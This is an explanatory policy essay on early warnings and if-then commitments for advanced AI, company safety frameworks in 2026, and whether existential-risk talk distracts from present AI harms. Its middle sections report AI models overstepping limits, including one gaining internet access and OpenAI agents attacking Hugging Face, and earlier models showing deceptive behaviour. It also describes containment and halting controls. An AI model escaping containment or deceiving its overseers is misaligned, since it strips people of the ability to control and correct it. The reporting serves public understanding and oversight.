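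For their other illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about what machine learning lacked compared with human intelligence. They drew the map themselves, so they regard it as far from definitive. It suggested three canaries:

- representing the parts of a problem separately, so that a system can recombine them
- flexible memory, which lets a system keep learning and revise what it knows
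- reasoning about things it cannot see, such as other people's intentions

Five years later, these canaries would have been hard to use as alarms. On the map, grammar and mathematical reasoning both depend on the first canary. Language models have since become excellent at both, but there was no agreed moment when they acquired the underlying ability. They also solved famous mathematical problems while still lacking much of the second canary, since current agents do not learn during a task as people do. The voter example was a better forecast of the technology, because fluent chatbots arrived within two years. But the two influence campaigns that OpenAI attributed to China in 2026 mostly drew little engagement, so the warning came well before any large harm.

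Cremer and Whittlestone would accept some false alarms because they think spending a little too much on monitoring is better than missing something important. That is reasonable if a warning leads to closer study, but false alarms would be expensive if each one stopped a company from releasing its products.

### Promises made in advance

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective step if AI reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Someone who expects dangerous AI soon can sign such a promise, and so can someone who thinks it will never arrive, who would expect to do little more than some testing.

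In Karnofsky's main example, the "if", which he calls a tripwire, is a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, and the model would have to give them more than, say, a 10% chance of success. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in a form from which a determined person reliably fails to get such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

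Nobody can test this directly, because that would involve making the weapon. Researchers can ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with harmless materials, or check whether a model answers novices' questions as well as an expert would. Most tests in 2024 were simpler still, such as exam questions in biology. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do the harder task, but one that passes might still be harmless. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the promise takes effect when a model gets close to the tripwire.

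The longer the protections take to prepare, the larger the buffer has to be. The table shows how much longer the tasks AI can do would become during that time, at each of METR's three doubling times.

| Time needed to prepare | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 17 times | 7 times | 4 times |
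| 18 months | 71 times | 18 times | 7 times |

Suppose a model became dangerous once it could do 100-hour tasks, and the protections took a year to prepare. At the middle rate, the promise would have to take effect when models could do tasks of about 14 hours. Task length is only a rough measure of danger, but the calculation shows why protections that are slow to prepare must be triggered early, when the evidence of danger will still look weak.

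Karnofsky acknowledges that companies will not keep voluntary promises forever if large profits depend on breaking them, so governments will eventually have to enforce them. He also says the promises suit sudden disasters better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Early versions may need an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a less careful rival is about to overtake it.

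People can also fail to act when a trigger is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that someone in 2020 might have promised a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done this, and companies carried on. The post concludes that developers should now act as if they had made that promise. A sceptic could answer that the trigger was badly chosen, since early examples of deception did little harm, but almost any trigger will look badly chosen to somebody by the time a company reaches it.

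### As the thresholds came near

In 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had frameworks of this kind, and all three discussed pausing if their safeguards were not ready. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. The new version let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's record the next month was mixed. It released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections it had promised for models that could help with biological weapons. It was not sure the model had reached that level of capability but could not rule it out, so the buffer worked as Karnofsky intended. About a week earlier, however, the company had relaxed the matching security standard, which no longer covered theft by insiders who already had access to systems that handle the model.

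The framework has changed further since then. The Carnegie Endowment described the 2024 version as committing Anthropic to pause development and release when necessary. The current policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic lists three new versions between the end of April and early July 2026.

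Companies can have legitimate reasons to revise such rules. Karnofsky predicted in 2024 that many of the first tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived within a year or two. But a promise is not really binding if the company can rewrite it as the threshold approaches, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company is fixing a flawed rule or backing out of its promise.

The best test so far came in November 2026 and concerned Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of progress. Zinner compares three versions of the company's stock-market filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had happened before. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

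It was sensible to count expectations, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. METR had calculated that figures in Anthropic's confidential August risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling, while the public version gave a weaker impression. The disadvantage is that nobody outside the company can check an expectation. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much faster it expects progress to be.

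The immediate consequences were modest. Zinner found no separate announcement, and Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications". Its policy for this stage includes recording all critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and doing more security research. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had already finished one of the planned steps in October, an automated system meant to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as hundreds of outside testers could.

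Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks. Johnson reports that the company also restricted its own employees' use of the model and will try waiting two weeks before it uses frontier models to train later ones. Anthropic said it delayed the model because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models, and it did not cite the research threshold. So the delay is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue to fix a safeguard, but much weaker evidence that crossing a threshold makes a company slow down.

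### After the incidents

OpenAI reacted more directly to things that had gone wrong. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. On September 20, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, and it resumed on October 1. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models constantly try to break the containment. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. Staff must also make a written, evidence-based case that a model is safe, and the model must pass one review before employees use it and another before release.

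This is evidence that a company can act quickly after a warning. But the incidents were small enough to learn from, and a first accident of the most serious kind might not be. OpenAI also chose when to stop and when to start again, and nobody knows whether it would have paused for six months. The case wasn't a fair test of waiting for a warning, because by 2026 OpenAI had been writing safety rules for years and METR already had people who could examine OpenAI's monitoring. A company that had dismissed the subject until that summer would have had much less to work with.

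The US government has moved more slowly, apart from the export controls it placed on two of Anthropic's models in June. The White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei writes that the accord recommends steps similar to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

Congress had three major AI proposals by December 4, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies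 and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Amodei has called for similar legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has promised to make AI regulation a priority for his party's new majority, according to Johnson. That majority takes office in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again.

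Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it on the first day of the new session, they would begin in July 2028. By then, at METR's middle rate, AI would be doing tasks about 18 times as long as when the law passed. The AI Futures Project expects an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

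## Does planning for advanced AI draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction argument holds that concern about advanced AI diverts attention or resources from present harms. For example, if Congress spends most of its time for AI on frontier models in 2027, it will have less time for biased hiring software, deepfakes and lost jobs. The argument is one of the most common objections to planning early, and some of the people who make it studied language models long before most politicians had heard of them. But people can often deal with two problems at once, so the argument needs evidence that one concern displaces the other.

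### From "Stochastic Parrots" to the pause letter

In March 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models could be too big. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings together likely words without understanding them. They warned that training ever larger models uses a lot of energy, and that text from the internet over-represents some groups and passes prejudices on to the models. They also expected people to read meaning into fluent text where there was none, as Weizenbaum had seen people do with his chatbot ELIZA. They advised developers to weigh the environmental harm and financial cost first, and to collect only as much text as they could properly document.

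These critics took early systems seriously. They doubted that models like GPT-3 understood anything, but they wanted people to act on the risks at once.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, responded to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that it ignored how AI companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with an imagined utopia or apocalypse. They also thought that talk of powerful digital minds hides the responsibility of the people who build the systems. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

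That June, the editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, in the scientific journal Nature, also argued that talk of doomsday does damage in two ways. First, it leads countries to imagine an all-powerful machine and race to build it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Second, it allows company executives to dominate the debate and leaves other people out.

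Alex Hanna, a colleague of Gebru's at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* for Scientific American. They list harms they thought regulators were missing: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They accuse corporate labs of publishing poor research that directs regulators towards "imaginary scenarios".

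The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies AI's effects on society, makes a broader criticism, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because people can use it to justify nearly any harm. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who argued that people are not set up to solve climate change by cooperating, so it makes sense to build more data centres and let AGI solve it. The institute adds that a supposedly unstoppable race to AGI gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while current AI affects their citizens. Schmidt's argument, however, relies on AGI's promised benefits, so someone can reject it and still want governments to prepare for the dangers of advanced AI.

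### The argument in autumn 2026

The argument became much more prominent in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed in a post that drew more than 37 million views, putting the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Within about a week, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had joined calls for a slowdown, as Lennard (2026) recounts in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

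*The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports an interview with Gebru two days after President Trump and a group of technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Gebru considers the warnings about extinction overblown. She said company leaders advertise their faulty products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobby to police themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

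Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, takes the danger more seriously. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he told Axios in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). But he worries that this leaves no room to discuss anything else, such as how to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. Giving jobs and schools more attention could largely address his concern, but not Gebru's, because she thinks the warnings themselves mislead people about what AI is and who is to blame for it.

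Others fall between the two. Gary Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, though not soon, and thinks many of AI's risks are real. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that ten years of warnings about doom have mostly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. The science writer Philip Ball believes Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he worries that claims like theirs obscure fraud, deepfakes and copyright violations, intentionally or not.

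These critics do not all claim the same thing, and evidence for one of their claims may be irrelevant to another.

| Version | What its supporters claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms | Concern about present harms, or coverage of them, falls as talk of catastrophe rises |
| Legislative time | Politicians write rules for future systems instead of present ones | Legislatures pass fewer or weaker laws on present harms |
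| Money | Funders pay for work on catastrophe instead | Groups that work on present harms lose income |
| Liability | Companies point to future dangers to avoid answering for their products | Regulators or courts go easier on companies because of such talk |

Mollick's complaint is about attention, and Gebru's is mostly about liability. The first three versions could be true even if every AI executive were completely honest, while the fourth doesn't depend on public attention being limited.

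### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues, who criticised the checkpoints argument, also restated the distraction argument as explicit steps and tested them. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and published the pause letter that Gebru's group attacked. Their version goes roughly like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
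   - It increases hype and investment.
   - It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
   - It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
   - It leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts them.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the first premise requires all four effects, which makes this version of the argument easier to refute than the one most critics believe. For example, if executives steer hearings towards the distant future, that could distract attention from present harms even if investment would have grown anyway.

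Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than worry about AI, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry. Marcus's claim that venture capitalists put in billions more whenever someone predicts doom has the same weakness. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the alarm of September 2026, whereas one would expect them to rise if fear attracted investors. But a few days of share prices are weak evidence, and venture capitalists may react differently from the stock market.

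Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that existential risk gave executives their influence. Powerful industries have always had a say in policy, and they usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. Academics, politicians and campaigners signed the best-known statement on extinction risk in 2023 alongside the executives. This is a reasonable reply about where the influence came from, but not about how executives have used it. The White House ceremony in 2026 fits the critics' description well, because company leaders responded to public alarm by signing standards that nobody can enforce.

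They are least convincing about whether companies steer discussion towards the future. Their main counterexample is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called biased and inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company has to respond when its product embarrasses it in public. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes a better example for the critics from the year before. When Altman testified to Congress, he proposed licences for AI but added that they were "not for what these models are capable of today", and he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. The White House then negotiated voluntary commitments with the leading developers, but these covered only models more powerful than any that existed, and not the products the companies were selling.

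The evidence that policymakers were still addressing present harms was stronger when Swoboda and colleagues wrote. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, which covered the largest models, and had signed several bills about deepfakes. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers. Politicians have since paid more attention to frontier models, so the claim needs newer evidence.

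On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues deny that attention to one problem always comes at the expense of another. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might want to spend money on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". That is a fair verdict on the evidence its advocates had offered, but the argument may still be partly true.

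### What headlines do to readers

The most careful test of the claim about attention is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

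Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate risks such as bias, and a third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to sound like the New York Times.

The participants then rated several dangers. In the first study, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans judged how capable AI was of causing them. The researchers realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in May they split it in two, asking 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each outcome was within ten years and how big its impact would be. In June they asked 4,800 more Americans all three questions.

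The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating, with adjusted P values in brackets. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted these values upwards because they tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
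|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (0.00) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (0.00) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (scale of 1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks (scale of 1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

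Headlines about extinction made people take extinction somewhat more seriously. Nearly all the changes in their views of immediate risks were also upward, but most were too small to distinguish from chance. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The exception is the last row. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the expected impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, as the distraction argument predicts. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and Study 3 did not repeat it. The figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely under Study 3's conditions. But Study 3 had no British participants, and its participants rated all the statements, whereas those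 in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. If the two studies were about equally precise, their average would be a drop of about 0.15 points, which is not clearly different from zero.

The article's title therefore overstates its results. Hoes and Gilardi are more accurate in the text, where they write that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction.

The experiments also measured something narrower than what worries most critics. People gave their opinions just after reading five headlines, and they could rate every danger as high as they liked. Editors, committees and foundations have to choose between topics because their space, time and money are limited. A senator might care about deepfakes as much as ever and still hold the next hearing on superintelligence. The experiments count against the idea that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring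 about present harms, but they don't show what happens to news coverage, budgets or laws.

### Searches and news coverage

Present harms may not get less coverage even if a greater share of AI news is about extinction. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that newspapers print 100 articles a month about AI, 10 about extinction and 90 about present harms. After a scare, 40% are about extinction. If the total stays at 100, articles about present harms fall to 60. If it rises to 150, they stay at 90, and if it doubles to 200, they rise to 120. Testing this version of the argument therefore requires counting the articles about present harms, not just measuring their share.

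Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an analysis of Google searches after the first surge of concern, in the spring of 2023. The analysis was meant to separate the effect of existential risk from general interest in AI. More searches about existential risk were associated with fewer about copyright and more for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Both changes were fairly small, at about 0.3 standard deviations. Most of the other effects were too close to zero to measure, including those for Gebru and for "algorithmic bias". The analysis could not account for everything else in the news, so it is weak evidence, but a strong distraction effect would probably have been visible.

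Lennard's article contains some evidence about the second surge, in September 2026, though she uses it to make a different point. She finds it suspicious that executives began warning about extinction just as Americans were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. To show how strong the opposition was, she links to recent reports in the New York Times and the Guardian, one of them about waste water from data centres. If the warnings were meant to draw attention away from this opposition, they do not seem to have worked very well, since voters were still angry about data centres at the midterm elections in November.

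Critics were also able to make the distraction argument in many prominent places. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) notes that Bender had already made the argument to the BBC in May. Citing this coverage against the critics is slightly unfair, because an interview about whether extinction is a distraction is still about extinction, and Bender would presumably have preferred to talk about working conditions.

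In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, so that journalists assume the people who build the technology must know best. Counting articles would not answer this complaint. When Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight, the interviewer said only "Wow". Ball is right that journalists should have asked where the number came from. But their failure to ask is not a reason to stop discussing advanced AI, since better questions would improve the discussion.

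### What legislatures passed

Laws are a better test than opinions or headlines of whether planning for advanced AI draws legislators' attention away from present harms. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 121 AI laws enacted by American states in the first half of 2025 and 109 by July 1, 2026. Over the same periods, the number of laws on data centres went from 27 to 28. In the whole of 2025, the states enacted 159 laws on AI and 37 on data centres.

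US states passed 268 laws on AI from the start of 2025 to July 2026, but very few deal with frontier models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), three states had passed frontier laws by October: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois. These laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Not all of the other laws protect people from present harms, since some are about how governments use AI themselves. Still, it would be hard to argue that frontier models have dominated state lawmaking on AI.

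Chatbots have been a far more popular subject. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the start-up advocacy group Engine, reports that lawmakers in 34 states introduced close to 100 bills on chatbots and that at least a dozen became law, more than in any other category. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) also counts nearly 100 bills. *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, instead describes health care as the year's dominant subject. It reports tighter rules on how insurers use AI to approve treatment, and new duties for employers to audit the AI they use in decisions about staff. The chatbot and health care categories may partly overlap, because a law on mental-health chatbots could fall under either.

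The pattern was the same in 2025, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* tracked 210 bills. Nine bills regulating particular uses of AI were enacted or about to be, and legislators concentrated on health, especially mental health and companion chatbots. People's attachment to chatbots, which Weizenbaum noticed in the 1960s, has thus led to more state laws than the fear of superintelligence has.

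A short law about labels adds as much to these counts as a strict one, and nobody knows how many laws the states would have passed if no one had mentioned extinction. Federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI at all are a more obvious explanation for the fall from 121 to 109 than distraction, though distraction could in principle have played a part. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* explains that an executive order President Trump issued at the end of 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The July figures also predate September's surge of concern, and most state legislatures had already finished for the year by then, so the 2027 sessions will be the first real test of the surge's effect.

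The AI Now Institute would answer that talk about AGI helped produce the federal hostility to regulation. It argues that both the Biden and the Trump administrations have tried to push American companies ahead in a race to AGI, and that warnings about existential risk encourage the idea of a race by making AI look all-powerful. This argument has some merit, since a politician who believes that AI will decide the balance of power may see every rule as helping China. But it is mainly an argument against racing, and many of the people who warn about existential risk also oppose the race. The pause letter, for example, called for halting it for at least six months.

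The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which address present harms such as discrimination, after the duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect. This sequence does not establish that concern about frontier AI displaced concern about present harms. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, and the same amending law added a ban on sexual deepfakes, which are a present harm.

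The legislative version is more plausible for national governments and summits than for the states. Congress passes few laws, and only a handful of its members and staff know much about AI. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk were about dangers related to existential risk. Before the summit, O'Shaughnessy warned that the choice of forum also matters, because superintelligence looks like a security issue and governments therefore take it to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups have no seat. This could reduce those groups' influence even if parliaments passed just as many laws.

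### Who gets the money

Marcus guesses that the people he calls Doomers have raised close to a billion dollars, possibly more, but he gives no breakdown. He complains that the money has failed to make AI safe, not that it would otherwise have gone to people harmed by AI. To support the claim that this fundraising takes money from work on present harms, one would have to show that organisations doing that work lost funding because of it.

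Funders did not cut their support for work on AI's present harms in 2023. The Ford Foundation, an important funder of this work, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Gebru and Hanna work, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI's present harms, but they gave no timetable.

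The August grants came three months after hundreds of researchers and executives had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so that was probably too soon for any shift in attitudes to affect their funding. The figures also cover only a few recipients and end in 2023, so they rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slow decline since then.

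Whether AI safety takes resources from work on present harms also depends on where each side's money comes from. If a donor worried about extinction funds AI safety instead of malaria nets, groups working on biased algorithms lose nothing. They are worse off only if a foundation that used to support them moves its funding to safety, or if talented people who would have joined them take safety jobs instead. Shifts in hiring are harder to track than grants, and could matter more in a small field.

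Both sides have far less money than the companies they want to restrain. Investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023, about 25 times Marcus's guess at the funding for a decade of work on existential risk.

### Regulatory capture and liability

Of the four versions, the claim that companies use future danger to escape responsibility is most directly about their motives. The 2023 commitments are still the best evidence for it, because companies made promises about hypothetical models while their actual models were fabricating facts and many companies were laying off their "responsible AI" teams.

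It is less clear what the companies avoided. The commitments were voluntary, so a version that covered existing products wouldn't have made anyone liable for them either. People have continued to sue under existing law, as Megan Garcia did in the case that Character.AI settled. Nothing suggests that a court has treated a chatbot company more leniently because its executives were worried about extinction.

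The charge of regulatory capture can also be hard to test. OpenAI opposed earlier state bills on frontier models but endorsed the one in Illinois. That law goes further than those in California and New York by requiring outside audits from 2028. Engine reports that the company described this as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that everyone else follows. A critic can say OpenAI opposed the earlier bills because it wants to regulate itself and endorsed this one because the rules suit it. Both may be true, but a charge that fits anything a company does is not much use. It would be more informative to ask whether small competitors can afford to comply with the law and whether it replaces any liability OpenAI would otherwise have had.

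Companies have also used the distraction argument. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Meta had an interest in this view, since rules for frontier models would apply to it too. If warnings of extinction should be discounted because they suit OpenAI, so should the distraction argument because it suited Meta. It would be better to judge both on the evidence.

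When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, many reports said the model had "gone rogue". Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In her view, the problem was the company's lack of proper security. Gebru and colleagues had warned in 2023 that this way of talking "misattributes agency" by treating a product as if it were responsible for harm.

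Critics are right that studying a model's behaviour can obscure who is to blame, but it can also increase what we expect of the model's maker. A company that trains a reckless model and then leaves it connected to the internet has made two mistakes and is responsible for both. Anthropic first described its own incidents as mostly an operational failure. If it had kept to that account, better configuration would have seemed enough to prevent a repeat.

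### Whether the danger is real

People who call planning for advanced AI a "distraction" from present harms usually assume that it matters less than addressing those harms. Whether they are right depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is, and the distraction argument alone is not enough to establish that likelihood.

In *Nature and the Machines*, Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly (2023) mainly complain that Nature's editorial failed to consider what would happen if the journal was wrong. Overestimating the danger would waste some attention, but if Nature underestimates it and people listen, the harm could be enormous. Like Price's argument for a low bar, this reply is open to the objection about Pascal's mugging. It also assumes that wasting attention does little harm, and Hanna and Bender could object that this isn't true for someone whom the police have wrongly arrested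 because of a computer's mistake.

Many critics support their argument by denying that current AI could lead to anything so dangerous. Hanna and Bender wrote that language models cannot reason, and compared them to an enormous Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. That was debatable in 2023, and it is very hard to defend now that AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. O'Shaughnessy was more careful, accepting that evidence might someday show superintelligence to be more than science fiction, but he asked leaders to concentrate on other problems until it did. He was unsure whether models would keep improving with more data and computing power, and noted that investment in driverless cars had not yet paid off. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Waymo now runs a large driverless taxi service.

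None of this shows that extinction is likely, and it doesn't help someone whom a biased program has denied a loan. O'Shaughnessy's 2023 point that politicians have limited time still holds, but it is now harder to justify dividing that time on the assumption that advanced AI is fiction.

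## Can the same measures address present harms and advanced AI?

Some laws can address both present harms and advanced AI, so legislators who use them would have to choose between the two less often. But these laws are hard to identify when people sort every AI problem into "near-term" or "long-term".

### Two labels for four differences

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these two labels run together four separate questions:

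- *Capabilities:* does the problem come from today's AI or from much more advanced systems?
- *Impacts:* would it affect society immediately or far into the future?
- *Certainty:* is it well understood or speculative?
- *Extremity:* how large could the harm be?

Each answer is a matter of degree, and the four don't have to line up. Here is one way to place three current issues:

| | Biased hiring software | Attachment to companion chatbots | AI that automates AI research |
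|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Simple systems, long in use | Today's language models | Somewhat beyond today's public models |
| Impacts | Immediate, but could entrench inequality for decades | Immediate for some users, unknown for children who grow up with them | Possibly within a few years, and lasting |
| Certainty | Fairly high | High for the attachment, lower for the harm | Low for the consequences |
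| Extremity | Serious for each applicant | Severe in a few cases, unclear overall | Possibly extreme |

Chatbots fit neither label well. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such cases, especially the lasting effects of current systems. For example, today's algorithms might make some injustices irreversible, or gradually change what people expect to keep private.

A problem labeled "long-term" may emerge before the rules for a "near-term" one take effect. The EU's duties for hiring software start in December 2027, while the AI Futures Project expects an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive during 2027.

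They also lead people to talk past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

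*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), gives researchers who worry about advanced AI and those who work on present harms reasons to read each other's work. Researchers worried about advanced AI should care about present issues because today's policies, research directions and collaborations could affect later outcomes. Their forecasts and contingency plans could in turn help people working on present harms. The first draft of the EU's AI Act left out general-purpose models, and might have benefited from such forecasts and plans.

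Few researchers seem to have taken this advice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model grade 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety, and checked some of the grades themselves. About 95% of the papers hardly engaged with the other field. Only 59 tried to combine the two fields' concerns, and 32 rejected the other field's outlook. Many of the rest, such as papers on technical bugs, had no particular reason to engage. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. But by their keyword count, 51% of authors with at least two papers had touched on both subjects.

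### Backing one policy for different reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggest that AI researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with advanced AI cooperate through what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, two people can support a traffic light at a dangerous crossing, one to protect children and the other to lower insurance costs.

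The term comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on narrow reasons for it, without settling the underlying principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they turn to something more specific. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example.

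They set two conditions. The disagreement has to look hard to resolve, at least in the time available, and the practical problem has to be urgent. They think several AI policies qualify:

- norms about publishing research that people could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation
- limits on hidden surveillance and manipulation

People focused on present harms may fear, for instance, that a published model will be used for fraud and disinformation, while people focused on advanced AI may fear that far more powerful systems will later be released openly. Either fear would have been a reason to support OpenAI's cautious release of GPT-2.

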